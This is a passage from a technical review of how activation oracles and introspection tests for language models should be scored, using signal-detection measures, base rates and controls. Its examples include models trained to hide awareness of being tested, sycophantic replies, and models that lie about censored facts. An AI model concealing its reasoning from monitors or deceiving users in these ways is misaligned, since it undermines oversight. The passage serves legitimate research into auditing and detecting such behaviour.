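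The choices in this table vary with the injected concept, which would not happen if the model detected only that something had changed. Across all nine concepts, the answers carry 1.05 bits of information about which one was injected, out of a possible 3.17. With another prompt, the figure rose to 1.66. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist in a model without the model recognising them as an injected thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. For example, injecting "love" could make "love" the item the model is most likely to pick from any list. A researcher can still use the answers to learn about what the activations contain, but they don't show that the model uses its detection of the change to name the concept.

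Researchers also disagree about whether detecting a change without naming it should count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models which pass the detection test cannot reliably tell an injection from a comparable change to the input text, which suggests they are sensitive to anomalies in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts anomaly detection as introspective access, provided that the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer. The two positions differ mainly over how to define introspection, and under either definition a correct "yes" is weak evidence that the model can say what changed.

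### Separate circuits for detecting and naming

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside a model for the cause of this split between detection and naming. They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. To measure naming separately, they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then had the model complete the sentence with what the thought was about. Detection was highest when concepts were injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injections moved towards the late layers.

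Macar and colleagues' account of detection resembles weighing evidence against a criterion. The evidence comes from hundreds of thousands of features (patterns of activity in the network), each of which becomes more active as the injection moves the activations in a particular direction. Some are specific to a subject, such as a geology feature that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text. These features suppress a much smaller set in later layers, which the researchers call gates. The gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. If the injection suppresses them enough, the model can answer "Yes".

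This arrangement would explain how a model can detect a concept and misname it. The early features contain information about the content, but they all act on the same gates, whose state reflects only how much unusual activity there was. When Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two easily detected concepts, both the difference and its reverse triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This makes a simple push towards "yes" less likely, because the reverse of a vector that pointed towards "yes" should point towards "no". Godet's noise account could still fit this result, since noise has no preferred direction.

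The default "No" comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma3-27B reported a detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, which is a d′ of zero. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms remained frequent after training on example replies but nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

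Part of the default also seems connected with refusals. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusing from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that the model has more capacity for introspection than it normally shows. But the result may be only a change in criterion. The new rates give a d′ of 1.8, and the old d′ would have been the same if the true false-alarm rate had been about one in 850. The model also got no better at naming the concepts it detected, with 43% of detections named correctly before the removal and 38% after.

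A vector trained for this purpose and added permanently to the model had a larger effect. It raised detection of concepts not used in its training by 75 percentage points without adding any false alarms, which is hard to achieve by lowering the criterion alone.

The main evidence for separate circuits is an experiment in which the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model therefore still had access to the concept when it denied the injection. But the comparison is biased towards finding separate circuits, because the researchers had selected the gates for their effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". In the naming test, the reply already began with "Yes", so the gates had little left to influence.

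Lederman and Mahowald's early stop strengthens the evidence because it made Qwen3-235B mention the concept less often but hardly changed detection. The two results together make a good case for at least partly separate mechanisms, although they come from different models. The separation may not be complete, since Macar and colleagues found that concepts that were easier to detect were also easier to name when injected in the middle-to-late layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve the choice of concept (correlation 0.68). But the correlations were about 0.2 and not significant in the two larger models they tested.

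## Base rates: what a "yes" is worth when the trait is rare

In the injection experiments, Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher would inject a thought on half of the trials. When Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on Qwen3-235B, they injected a concept in tens of thousands of trials and left it out in 30, so the stated share was far from the true one. Researchers call both shares base rates, and use the same term for the share of "yes" answers in a decoder's training or test questions. The true share determines how many of a decoder's "yes" answers are correct. The share in training can affect which criterion the decoder learns, and the share that a prompt states or implies can move the criterion from one question to the next.

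### How many "yes" answers are correct

Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 conversations for flattery, using a decoder with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half of the conversations contain flattery, the decoder answers "yes" to 40,000 of them and to 5,000 of the others, so 89% of its "yes" answers are correct. If only one conversation in a hundred contains flattery, it answers "yes" to 800 of those 1,000 and to 9,900 of the other 99,000, so only about 7.5% of its 10,700 "yes" answers are correct.

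Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

P(trait | "yes") = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

The rule is easier to use with odds. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the trait is present by H/F, which is 8 in both audits. In the first audit, even odds become 8 to 1, and in the second, odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99.

A better hit rate hardly helps when the trait is rare. Even if the decoder caught every case of flattery, only 9% of its "yes" answers would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise the figure to 45%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, gives a real example. At a base rate of 2%, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini's share is higher, even though it detects fewer of the bad citations, because it raises far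 fewer false alarms. These figures imply an H/F of about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini. If half of the citations had been bad, 67% of GPT-5.1's flags and 83% of Gemini's would have been correct.

Karvonen and colleagues give one small example with a decoder. They asked Qwen3-8B for details about the film *Her* and found three errors among 14 details. They then asked an activation oracle whether the model was confident in each statement. The oracle flagged two of the three errors and one of the 11 correct details, a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. Two thirds of its flags were correct because errors were common. With one error per hundred details, the same rates would make about 7% of the flags correct. A single reply is far too little data to estimate either rate. Asking the model itself follow-up questions worked about as well as the oracle.

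The problem gets worse if researchers use the flagged cases as examples of the trait, for instance to train a probe. In the audit with rare flattery, more than nine in ten of those examples would be mislabeled. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes this kind of contamination in a dataset that a detector assembled.

### The best criterion for a rare trait

The decoder in the audit has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. With a stricter criterion it would raise fewer false alarms. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the criterion that gives the most correct answers. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the decoder should answer "yes" whenever the trait is more likely than not. That requires evidence strong enough to outweigh the odds against the trait, (1 − p)/p. For two bell curves of equal width,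 evidence at a distance x above the midpoint multiplies the odds by e^(xd′). Setting e^(cd′) equal to (1 − p)/p and taking logarithms gives

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

When p is 0.5, the logarithm is 0 and the best criterion is at the midpoint. When p is 0.01, c is 4.60/2.12 = 2.16. The hit rate falls to Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(−1.10), or about 14%, and the false-alarm rate to 0.06%. About two thirds of the "yes" answers are correct, but the decoder misses 86% of the flattery.

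This criterion is best only for accuracy, which is a poor goal here. With it, the decoder makes about 930 errors in 100,000 conversations, compared with 1,000 for a decoder that always answers "no".

The 14% figure also depends on assuming that the two curves are equally wide. Cacioli found that, for language models, the evidence varies about 1.67 times as much for present cases as for absent ones. At that ratio, a decoder with the same starting rates of 80% and 10% would still catch about 38% of the flattery at its best criterion, because more of its present cases have evidence strong enough to pass a high threshold.

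In most audits a miss does more harm than a false alarm, because someone can clear up a false alarm by reading the conversation. Maniscalco and colleagues account for this difference by adding ln(Q)/d′ to the criterion, where Q is the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. The table shows the effect for 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which contain flattery.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Flattery found | False alarms | "Yes" answers that are correct |
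|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 135 | 62 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 621 | 3,442 | 15% |
| 99 | 0 | 856 | 14,277 | 6% |

In the last row, a miss is bad enough relative to a false alarm to exactly offset the trait's rarity, so the criterion returns to the midpoint. An auditor who chooses that row accepts reading about 15,000 conversations to find 856 cases. The decoder's original criterion of 0.22 would be best if a miss were 62 times as bad as a false alarm.

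### Why a balanced benchmark does not predict an audit

Benchmarks for decoders usually contain equal numbers of cases with and without the trait, and so does much of the decoders' training data. Karvonen and colleagues built most of their yes/no training questions from correctly labeled texts, replacing the label with a wrong one in a random half of the cases. In the film review task, for example, "yes" was therefore the right answer about half the time, whatever the mix of positive and negative reviews.

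If a decoder learned this lesson perfectly, its criterion and its probabilities would suit a base rate of 50%. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one case in a hundred has the trait, the correct odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. In practice, decoders don't reliably apply the balance of their training to new questions. For example, the "No" default on the sycophancy test corresponds to a criterion near 3, which would maximise accuracy if about one reply in 58 were sycophantic.

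A decoder's accuracy depends on the share of test cases that have the trait, though its hit rate and false-alarm rate do not. Changing that share can therefore change which of two decoders is more accurate. In the earlier example, decoder B had a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and decoder C had 65% and 35%. On the balanced test, C was more accurate, with 65% against 57.5%. At a base rate of 1%, B's accuracy is 94% and C's is still 65%. B's "yes" answers are also correct about twice as often, 3.9% of the time against 1.8%. *HALLMARK* reports that the ranking of tools carries over from a benchmark to any base rate. This is true of rankings by hit rate divided by false-alarm rate, the ratio that determines how often a "yes" is correct at a given base rate, but not of rankings by accuracy.

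*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calls accuracy on a balanced test "a poor deployment guide" for the same reason. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% is 94.5% accurate on such a test. But when 1% of images are synthetic, only about 48% of the images it flags are synthetic.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it cannot reveal this problem either. In an example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), the share of correct flags varies more than tenfold with the base rate while the AUC stays the same. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore also reports the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which can matter more than the AUC when monitoring is costly. The decoder in the flattery audit has an AUC of 0.93, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would catch only 42% of the flattery, and 30%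 of its "yes" answers would be correct.

Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes many test cases in which the trait is absent. If a decoder raises no false alarms in 100 of these cases, its true rate could still be about 3%. With a hit rate of 80% and a base rate of 1%, the share of correct "yes" answers could then be anywhere from 21% to nearly 100%. The test cases also have to resemble the trait-absent cases in the audit. A benchmark that contrasts flattery with blunt criticism is a poor guide to false alarms on ordinary polite replies.

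An auditor can also raise the base rate by choosing where to look. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. For flattery, an auditor might check only conversations in which a user asks for an opinion on their own work. If one in ten of those contains flattery, 47% of the decoder's "yes" answers are correct instead of 7.5%. At the original base rate, if a second test had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the first's, a "yes" from both would be correct 39% of the time. Asking the same decoder again about the same activations helps much less, because it will probably repeat its mistake.

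### When the prompt states how common the answer is

A decoder could in principle use a base rate that the auditor puts in the question. Laubrock tested whether language models do this when judging whether AI wrote a text. He added a sentence to the prompt saying that AI had generated about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study. He then compared the results for 20% and 80% in 72 combinations of model, training stage, text collection and answer order.

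The criterion moved in 48 of the 72 comparisons, always towards "AI", and the shift was statistically reliable in 42 of them. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion had little room to move. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was reliable in 28 comparisons. The clearest evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied at both shares. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 of these, and sensitivity changed reliably in only 3.

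Bayes' rule also predicts how far the answers should move. Raising the share from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, a factor of 16, so the log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln 16 = 2.77 for every text. Before post-training, the six base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards, five shifted too far, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed. In Gemma 3 4B, the new share multiplied the odds of "AI" by 1.2 before post-training and by about 42,000 afterwards.

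Part of this change comes from scale, because the post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds to the texts themselves. Relative to the differences between texts, the effect of the stated share still grew in five of the six families. But when Laubrock tested three families with the human share named first, the effect grew in only one of them. This rewording conveys the same information but roughly halved the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, from 10.65 to 5.61.

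Stating a base rate should shift the log-odds by the same amount for every text. The shift was nearly uniform in the base models but varied considerably from text to text in the post-trained ones. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats the stated base rate less as background information and more as a cue to the expected answer. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues start from post-trained models, so they may respond the same way, although Laubrock tested models on judging texts rather than reading activations.

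### What "represented but misread" rests on

Laubrock's title makes a broader claim, that models represent who wrote a text but misread this information when they answer. Probes show that the information is present, but this is weak support by itself, since classifiers that only counted words did as well or better.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on two versions of Apertus 1.5 8B, from before and after it was trained to imitate example replies. On textbook summaries, the earlier version had a d′ of 0.43 and the later version had a d′ of −0.04. Laubrock replaced the later version's activations halfway through the network with the earlier version's. Its d′ stayed near zero when he did this at the words of the text, but rose to 0.41 when he did it at the question and answer cue that follow the text. This suggests that the training changed how the model used the text to answer the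 question, but left its representation of the text largely usable.

A training experiment supports this account. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its d′ on newspaper articles was 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training on random labels. On chat messages its d′ was −0.58, although probes still detected authorship about as accurately as before. The model had learned to rely on features that distinguish AI news from human news, and in the chats those features tended to indicate the wrong author.

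The title oversimplifies some of the results. In the lower layers of Apertus, swapping the activations of the text did change the answers. In a second task, where models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", training improved OLMo 2's answers, and at one layer the activations of the statement itself accounted for 82% of the improvement. So training can also change what a model represents. The authorship swaps cover only two models.

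### Leading questions

Asking a yes/no question can suggest that the hypothesis it names is likely. Someone who hears "Is the model flattering the user?" may infer that the questioner has a reason to suspect flattery. A decoder trained on human text might show the same effect and lower its criterion for answering "yes". In Laubrock's experiment, even a sentence stating a share of 50%, which favours neither answer, moved the criterion by 0.42 on average compared with no sentence.

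The effect should be greatest where the activations contain the least information, because the best criterion shifts by the change in log-odds divided by d′. If a question raises the apparent odds of the trait 16-fold, an ideal answerer lowers its criterion by 1.3 when d′ is 2.12 and by 5.5 when d′ is 0.5. At the lower d′, it answers almost entirely from the suggestion.

The suggestion in a question's wording need not affect the AUC if the auditor asks the same question in every case. It does harm when she varies the wording with her suspicions. If she asks "Is the model flattering the user?" about suspicious transcripts and "How is the model treating the user?" about the rest, she may find more flattery in the suspicious ones even if the decoder ignores the activations. Testing many hypotheses on one model also risks false alarms, since each hypothesis is unlikely to be true. With a false-alarm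 rate of 10%, 30 questions about traits the model lacks will produce three "yes" answers on average.

Open questions can be leading too. "What is the secret word?" presupposes that there is one, and the oracles never learned to reply that there isn't. When Karvonen and colleagues examined models trained to give risky advice, they asked the oracle only "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which doesn't hint at risk. An auditing agent could typically identify the subject of the training, such as finance, from the oracle's replies, but not that anything was wrong with the advice. Most of these models behaved normally outside that subject, so there may have been little more to find.

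*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a design that could measure the effect of naming a hypothesis. It compares a neutral question, such as whether a contract clause is "Valid" or "Void", with a yes/no question that names only the first option. If a model answers "yes" more often than it chose "Valid", the wording has increased its tendency to agree. Another version asks whether the model disagrees with the first option, so that "no" supports it. This helps to separate a tendency to agree from a tendency to say "yes".

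No one appears to have published such a test on a decoder. The closest is an experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo then took 16 replies that recommended walking and gave the published activation oracle for Qwen3-8B the activations from the point where the model stated its answer.

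| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

Naming the options helped, as detection theory predicts, but it also produced answers when there was nothing to report. On activations from unrelated texts, such as philosophy and recipes, the oracle answered "drive" to the last question 19 times out of 23. "Drive" is therefore weak evidence about the target model, and "walk" is stronger. Because the question names both options, the experiment doesn't show whether naming only one makes the oracle favour it. Asking "Is the model going to say walk?" and "Is the model going to say drive?" about the same activations would test that.

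The order of the options can also influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to cancel this effect. The researchers asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", repeated the question with the options reversed, and averaged the differences in logits. Interpreting the average still requires assuming that the model has a belief about this.

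A question can also lead a decoder to give its own answer instead of reporting the target model's. From activations just before the target model stated its answer, Jo's oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that the model initially favours walking and sometimes switches late. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always recommends walking when asked about this car wash. If the oracle recovered the situation from the activations and answered the question itself, it would also say "walk" in both groups. Jo showed that the oracle was not simply copying the word from the tokens it was reading, but it could still have been giving its own answer.

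## How to score a decoder so that bias is separated from information

As Jo's "walk" answers showed, an oracle's correct answers mean little unless we also count how often it gives the same answer when that answer is wrong. Good scoring mostly means adding this second count, using cases that allow a fair comparison.

### Cases that differ only in the trait

A yes/no test needs cases with the trait and cases without it, and the two groups should differ in no other way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows how easily this goes wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They used the sign as the correct answer for each prompt and checked whether an activation oracle could predict it from earlier activations.

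In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. When the oracle read only the first token of the prompt, its AUC was 0.967 if the model had no system prompt and 0.103 if a system prompt named the model's maker. Both figures reflect the oracle's ability to tell the two opening words apart, not to recognise a test. The AUC was near 1 or near 0 depending on which word happened to get the higher score. The researchers noticed this and discounted these results.

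For flattery, a matched pair might be two conversations about the same poem, one in which the model praises it against its own judgment and one in which it gives an honest opinion. A researcher can check how well the pairs are matched by training a simple word-counting classifier on the texts. If the classifier can separate the two groups, a decoder could also separate them from word counts alone, without detecting flattery.

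### Two wordings, two orders, one score

Next, the researcher asks about each case in both directions, as Dong and colleagues did with their tool questions: "Is the model flattering the user?" and "Is the model giving its honest opinion?" If L₁ and L₂ are the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit for the two questions, then

evidence = ½ (L₁ − L₂)

preference for "yes" = ½ (L₁ + L₂).

Suppose L₁ is −2 and L₂ is −5. The decoder answers "No" to both questions. These answers make no sense together if taken literally, but the evidence is +1.5 in favour of flattery and the preference is −3.5.

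A preference for one answer doesn't affect the AUC if it is the same in every case, but it can if it varies, as it did when concept injections pushed some models towards "yes" on unrelated questions. Asking the second question and taking half the difference between L₁ and L₂ removes both kinds of preference. The reversed question is seldom an exact opposite, so it is worth checking that L₁ tends to be high where L₂ is low. If they rise and fall together, the decoder is responding mainly to something other than the trait.

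Questions that name two options also need to be asked in both orders. In the evaluation-awareness study, the researchers scored the question about "evaluation" or "deployment" in each order and also averaged the two scores. They did this at three depths of the model, with and without an instruction to answer in one word, which makes 18 ways of reading the oracle.

The best of the 18 readings used a single order, with "deployment" first. Its median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.632, compared with 0.362 for the same model without the oracle's training. The untrained model's AUC is further from chance (0.5) than the oracle's, but in the wrong direction. When the researchers also picked the best of 18 readings for the untrained model, its AUC was 0.580, which reduces the gain from the oracle's training from 0.27 to 0.05. Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by committing to the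 average of both orders before seeing any results.

She then reports the AUC of the combined scores, along with the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c for the decoder's literal answers to the original question. The oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested on sycophancy had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. A reader would need both the AUC and c to tell that it needed a better threshold, not more information.

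### Extreme rates and margins of error

When a rate is 0 or 1, the log-linear correction keeps d′ finite:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (present cases + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (absent cases + 1).

The correction pulls every rate slightly towards one half, so researchers should apply it to all the decoders they compare, including those without extreme rates. It keeps the formula working but doesn't make up for a lack of data. A decoder that makes no errors gets a d′ of 3.96 with 20 cases in each group and 5.62 with 200, so researchers should report the number of cases with any d′ based on a corrected rate.

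Margins of error need similar care, because thousands of answers may concern only a few items. Torrielli and colleagues had 6,000 answers per method, but only 20 secret words. Suppose the true accuracy averages 40% across words, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Treating the 6,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, but the standard error from the choice of words alone is 25/√20, or 5.6 points.

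To allow for this, the researcher draws 20 words at random with replacement, keeps all the answers for each word drawn, and recomputes the score. She repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. If the same prompts recur across words, she can resample the prompts too. Torrielli and colleagues resampled words, prompts and question wordings together. On every oracle, the confidence from choosing from the list was still more informative than the probability of the free answer in at least 98% of the resamples.

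### Deciding in advance what counts as right

For open-ended questions, the researcher has to decide what counts as correct before she sees the answers. Li and colleagues followed the usual practice for Patchscopes, which is to insert the activation into each layer of the decoder in turn and count a success if any output contains the answer. On invented people with shuffled attributes, Patchscopes scored 24% for favourite sports and 27% for board games, while a LatentQA decoder, with one attempt per question, scored 8% and 1%. Li and colleagues suspect that this generous rule counted lucky guesses, because there are few well-known sports and games, and dozens of attempts will sometimes include the right one.

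A good rule can be simple, like taking the first listed word in the output, as Torrielli and colleagues did. Blasi Núñez and colleagues require a whole word, so that "dancer" does not count as "dance". Recording the right word's probability and rank, as Bersia and Gaintseva do, also helps, since a decoder may give the word a high probability without writing it.

Where no such rule will work, a language model has to act as judge, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts. In the evaluation-awareness study, one author reviewed 50 pieces of reasoning that the judge had labelled, and agreed with it in 47 cases on whether the model showed any awareness of a test. The judge had labelled 18 of the 50 as showing suspicion that the user meant to test the model, but the author confirmed only 14 of those.

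The judge should also have played no part in training the decoder. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild a text from a single activation, then had a second model, Qwen3-32B, answer questions using only the rebuilt text. Qwen3-32B also graded the answers and supplied the training reward, so part of the improvement may come from the decoder learning what Qwen3-32B rewards. As the scores rose, the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose too, in one case from 0.3% to 56%. They used a different judge for some further tests, on harmful requests and clinical summaries.

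The version of the decoder is another choice to make beforehand. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the describers could reveal hidden knowledge, notice that a hint had misled the model, and detect a fabrication the model hadn't disclosed. All scores improved early in training, but some fell with longer training. A researcher who picks the best version separately for each test will overstate what any single version can do.

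### What a mention is worth

Every answer should be scored against the truth of every case, as in the table of "moon", "book" and "rock". This gives two rates for each word: how often the decoder gives it when it is true, and how often when it is false. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which is H/F for a yes/no answer. Its base-2 logarithm is the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the word is true.

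Suppose a decoder mentions "book" in 90% of the cases where it is the secret and 40% of the others, and "moon" in 30% and 1%. Then a mention is worth

log₂(0.90 / 0.40) ≈ 1.2 bits for "book"

log₂(0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 4.9 bits for "moon".

A mention of "moon" multiplies the odds that "moon" is the secret by 30, while a mention of "book" multiplies the odds for "book" by only 2.25. The decoder is better at ruling out "book" than at detecting it, because the odds fall by a factor of 6 when "book" doesn't appear. It is missing from 10% of the cases where it is the secret and 60% of the cases where it isn't. When "moon" doesn't appear, its odds fall by a factor of only 1.4.

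The low rates have to be measured precisely. If the decoder mentioned "moon" in one of 100 cases where it was false, the true rate could be between about 0.03% and 5%, and a mention could provide from 2.5 to 10 bits. The log-linear correction keeps the ratio finite when there are no false mentions. A researcher also can't simply add the bits for "moon" and "night" in the same answer, because the decoder tends to produce them together.

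A quicker check for default answers is to count the outputs that exactly match the output for a different input. In Zhao and colleagues' system, these duplicates never exceeded 0.4% of outputs. But the check would miss a describer that mentions books in 40% of its descriptions and words each one differently.

The choice of false alternatives also affects the score. If they come from other conversations, a describer can do well just by recovering the topic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts such comparisons with harder ones, in which the alternative is the true account with one detail made false. Reconstruction training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from another, not for getting each claim about it right. The paper conjectures that a describer trained perfectly in this way could have an AUC of 1 on the first kind of comparison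 and hardly more than 0.5 on the second. For an audit, the alternative to "the model is flattering the user about a poem" should be "the model is criticising the poem honestly", not an account of a cooking lesson.

### One scale for both forms

Percentages from yes/no and open questions aren't comparable, because guessing and competition among words affect them differently. Information is a common unit. The mutual information between the true answer T and the decoder's answer A is

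I(T; A) = Σ p(t, a) log₂ [ p(t, a) / (p(t) p(a)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of a true answer t and a given answer a. It is the average number of bits that the answer supplies about the truth, and it is zero if the decoder gives the same mix of answers whatever the truth is.

Unlike the likelihood ratio, mutual information depends on how often each answer occurs. If half of the models hide the word in question, checking for "book" gives 0.21 bits on average and checking for "moon" gives 0.14, because "moon" is missing in most of the cases where it is the hidden word. If only one model in 20 hides the word, "moon" gives more, at 0.045 bits compared with 0.038 for "book". Any figure in bits should therefore be reported with the base rate.

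A yes/no answer can supply at most one bit, and it supplies a full bit only if both answers are equally common. For a trait present in 1% of cases, even a perfect answer supplies only 0.08 bits on average. If the question is instead which of 20 equally common secret words the model has, the answer can supply up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

When the decoder's probabilities are available, the researcher can use the log-score gain:

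G = average of [ log₂ q(t | activations) − log₂ q(t | no activations) ],

where q(t) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true answer. If the activations raise "moon" from 1% to 8%, the gain in that case is 3 bits, even if the decoder still writes "secret". The same formula works for yes/no questions and for choices from a list. Because it averages over all cases, including those where the activations lower the true answer's probability, a decoder cannot score well just by becoming more confident.

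But the comparison can overstate how much information a decoder extracts if the decoder behaves oddly without activations. Suppose that without them it gives each of 20 secret words a probability of 0.1% and almost all the remaining probability to "apple". If any activation makes it spread its probability evenly over the 20 words, the gain is log₂(5% / 0.1%), or 5.6 bits, even though its answer doesn't depend on which word is the secret. The researcher should therefore also compute the gain over the frequency with which each word is actually the secret, here 5%. Apart from sampling error, this gain cannot exceed the information the activations contain about the secret word, and in this example it is zero.

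The secret-word results look different on this scale. The table gives a lower bound on the information supplied by each oracle's single answers, calculated from the accuracies reported by Torrielli and colleagues and assuming that a generic answer such as "secret" supplies none.

| Oracle for | Free naming: accuracy | Free naming: bits, at least | Choice among 20: accuracy | Choice among 20: bits, at least |
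|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 1.7 | 64.6% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 1.0 | 53.3% | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 0.9 | 59.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 1.8 | 55.0% | 1.4 |

For Qwen3-8B, the list adds 23 percentage points of accuracy but perhaps only 0.2 bits of information. When this oracle fails at free naming, it usually writes a word that obviously isn't the secret, so the auditor knows she has no answer, whereas a wrong choice from the list is plausible. The table shows that a large gap in accuracy can go with a small gap in information. It doesn't show that free naming is better for Gemma-3-27B, because the bit values are minimums and the probabilities of all 20 words probably contain more information than the top choice alone.

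### A design from brain decoding

*Simulated Transcranial Ultrasound of Human Language Cortex* (Shalev, 2026) applies the same idea to brain recordings. It uses public scans of three people who each listened to about 15 hours of stories. A decoder has to write the text that a person heard in a 20-second window, while two verifiers only score a text they are given. The decoder and both verifiers use the same brain areas. Shalev added noise to the scans to simulate the much weaker signal that ultrasound would pick up through the skull.

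A verifier ranks the true passage among P false ones, and the score is log₂[(P + 1) / rank] bits. With 127 false passages, eighth place scores 4 bits. Random ranking would still average about 1.4 bits, because scores range from 0 bits for last place to 7 bits for first. Shalev therefore subtracts the same verifier's score on time-shifted brain data, so that chance level is zero.

To score the decoder, Shalev has a language model write 4,000 texts without brain data and counts how many are at least as close to the heard words as the decoded text is. If 124 are, the decoded text scores log₂(4,001 / 125), or 5 bits. Shalev then subtracts the average score of texts written without brain data, so that the decoder gets no credit for fluent English or typical story content.

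With clean scans, the verifiers reached their goal after 11 or 12 minutes of training data, while the decoder took 3.2 to 6.6 hours. The verifiers got there sooner because their goal was easier, 1 bit compared with about 5 for the decoder. Both verifiers and the decoder gained 2.6 to 4.2 bits for every tenfold increase in data. Noise produced a difference in these rates, which don't depend on the goals. With the noise power quadrupled, the decoder gained only 1.4 to 2.4 bits per tenfold increase, while the verifier that predicts the brain's response to each candidate text gained 3.6 to 4.1.

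The design has limits as a model for work on activations. The decoder and the verifiers are separate systems, so their results differ for reasons besides the task. With activations, a researcher can put both kinds of question to one activation oracle. A bit measured against passages from other stories is also not quite the same as a bit measured against invented texts. Shalev tested the verifiers only on the gist of a passage, with false options from other stories or other parts of the same story, and never with a paraphrase or a negated sentence. The ultrasound is simulated, and the sample is three people.

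### Information from somewhere else

A decoder can be right for reasons unrelated to the target model's state. Its answer may come from the question, its own knowledge, or the text the target model was reading, and each of these sources needs its own control.

Asking the question without activations measures how well the decoder can do from the wording and its own biases. But a decoder may behave abnormally without the activations it had in training, so the researcher should also swap in activations from another case. The decoder then gets normal input, and any success must come from something the two cases share. Shalev's time-shifted scans work the same way.

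The decoder's own knowledge is harder to exclude. Li and colleagues trained a decoder on facts about invented people and gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. It still named the right favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so luck could explain the result for countries but not for food. The decoder had recognised the person and answered from memory. In another test, a decoder correctly named the country of origin for 72% of people whose attributes suited their names, but for only 3% after the attributes were shuffled. Swapping activations can't expose this problem, because it changes the name along with everything else. The researcher needs cases where the target model and the decoder would give different answers.

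Jakkli and colleagues ran into this difficulty with censored facts. Qwen3 models know about events that the Chinese government censors, but lie about them or refuse to discuss them, so an oracle that could read the suppressed facts would be useful to an auditor. The researchers asked a Qwen3 model about the persecution of Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and gave the oracle the model's activations on these prompts. The oracle always distinguished the sensitive topics from harmless ones and could often state what the model was withholding.

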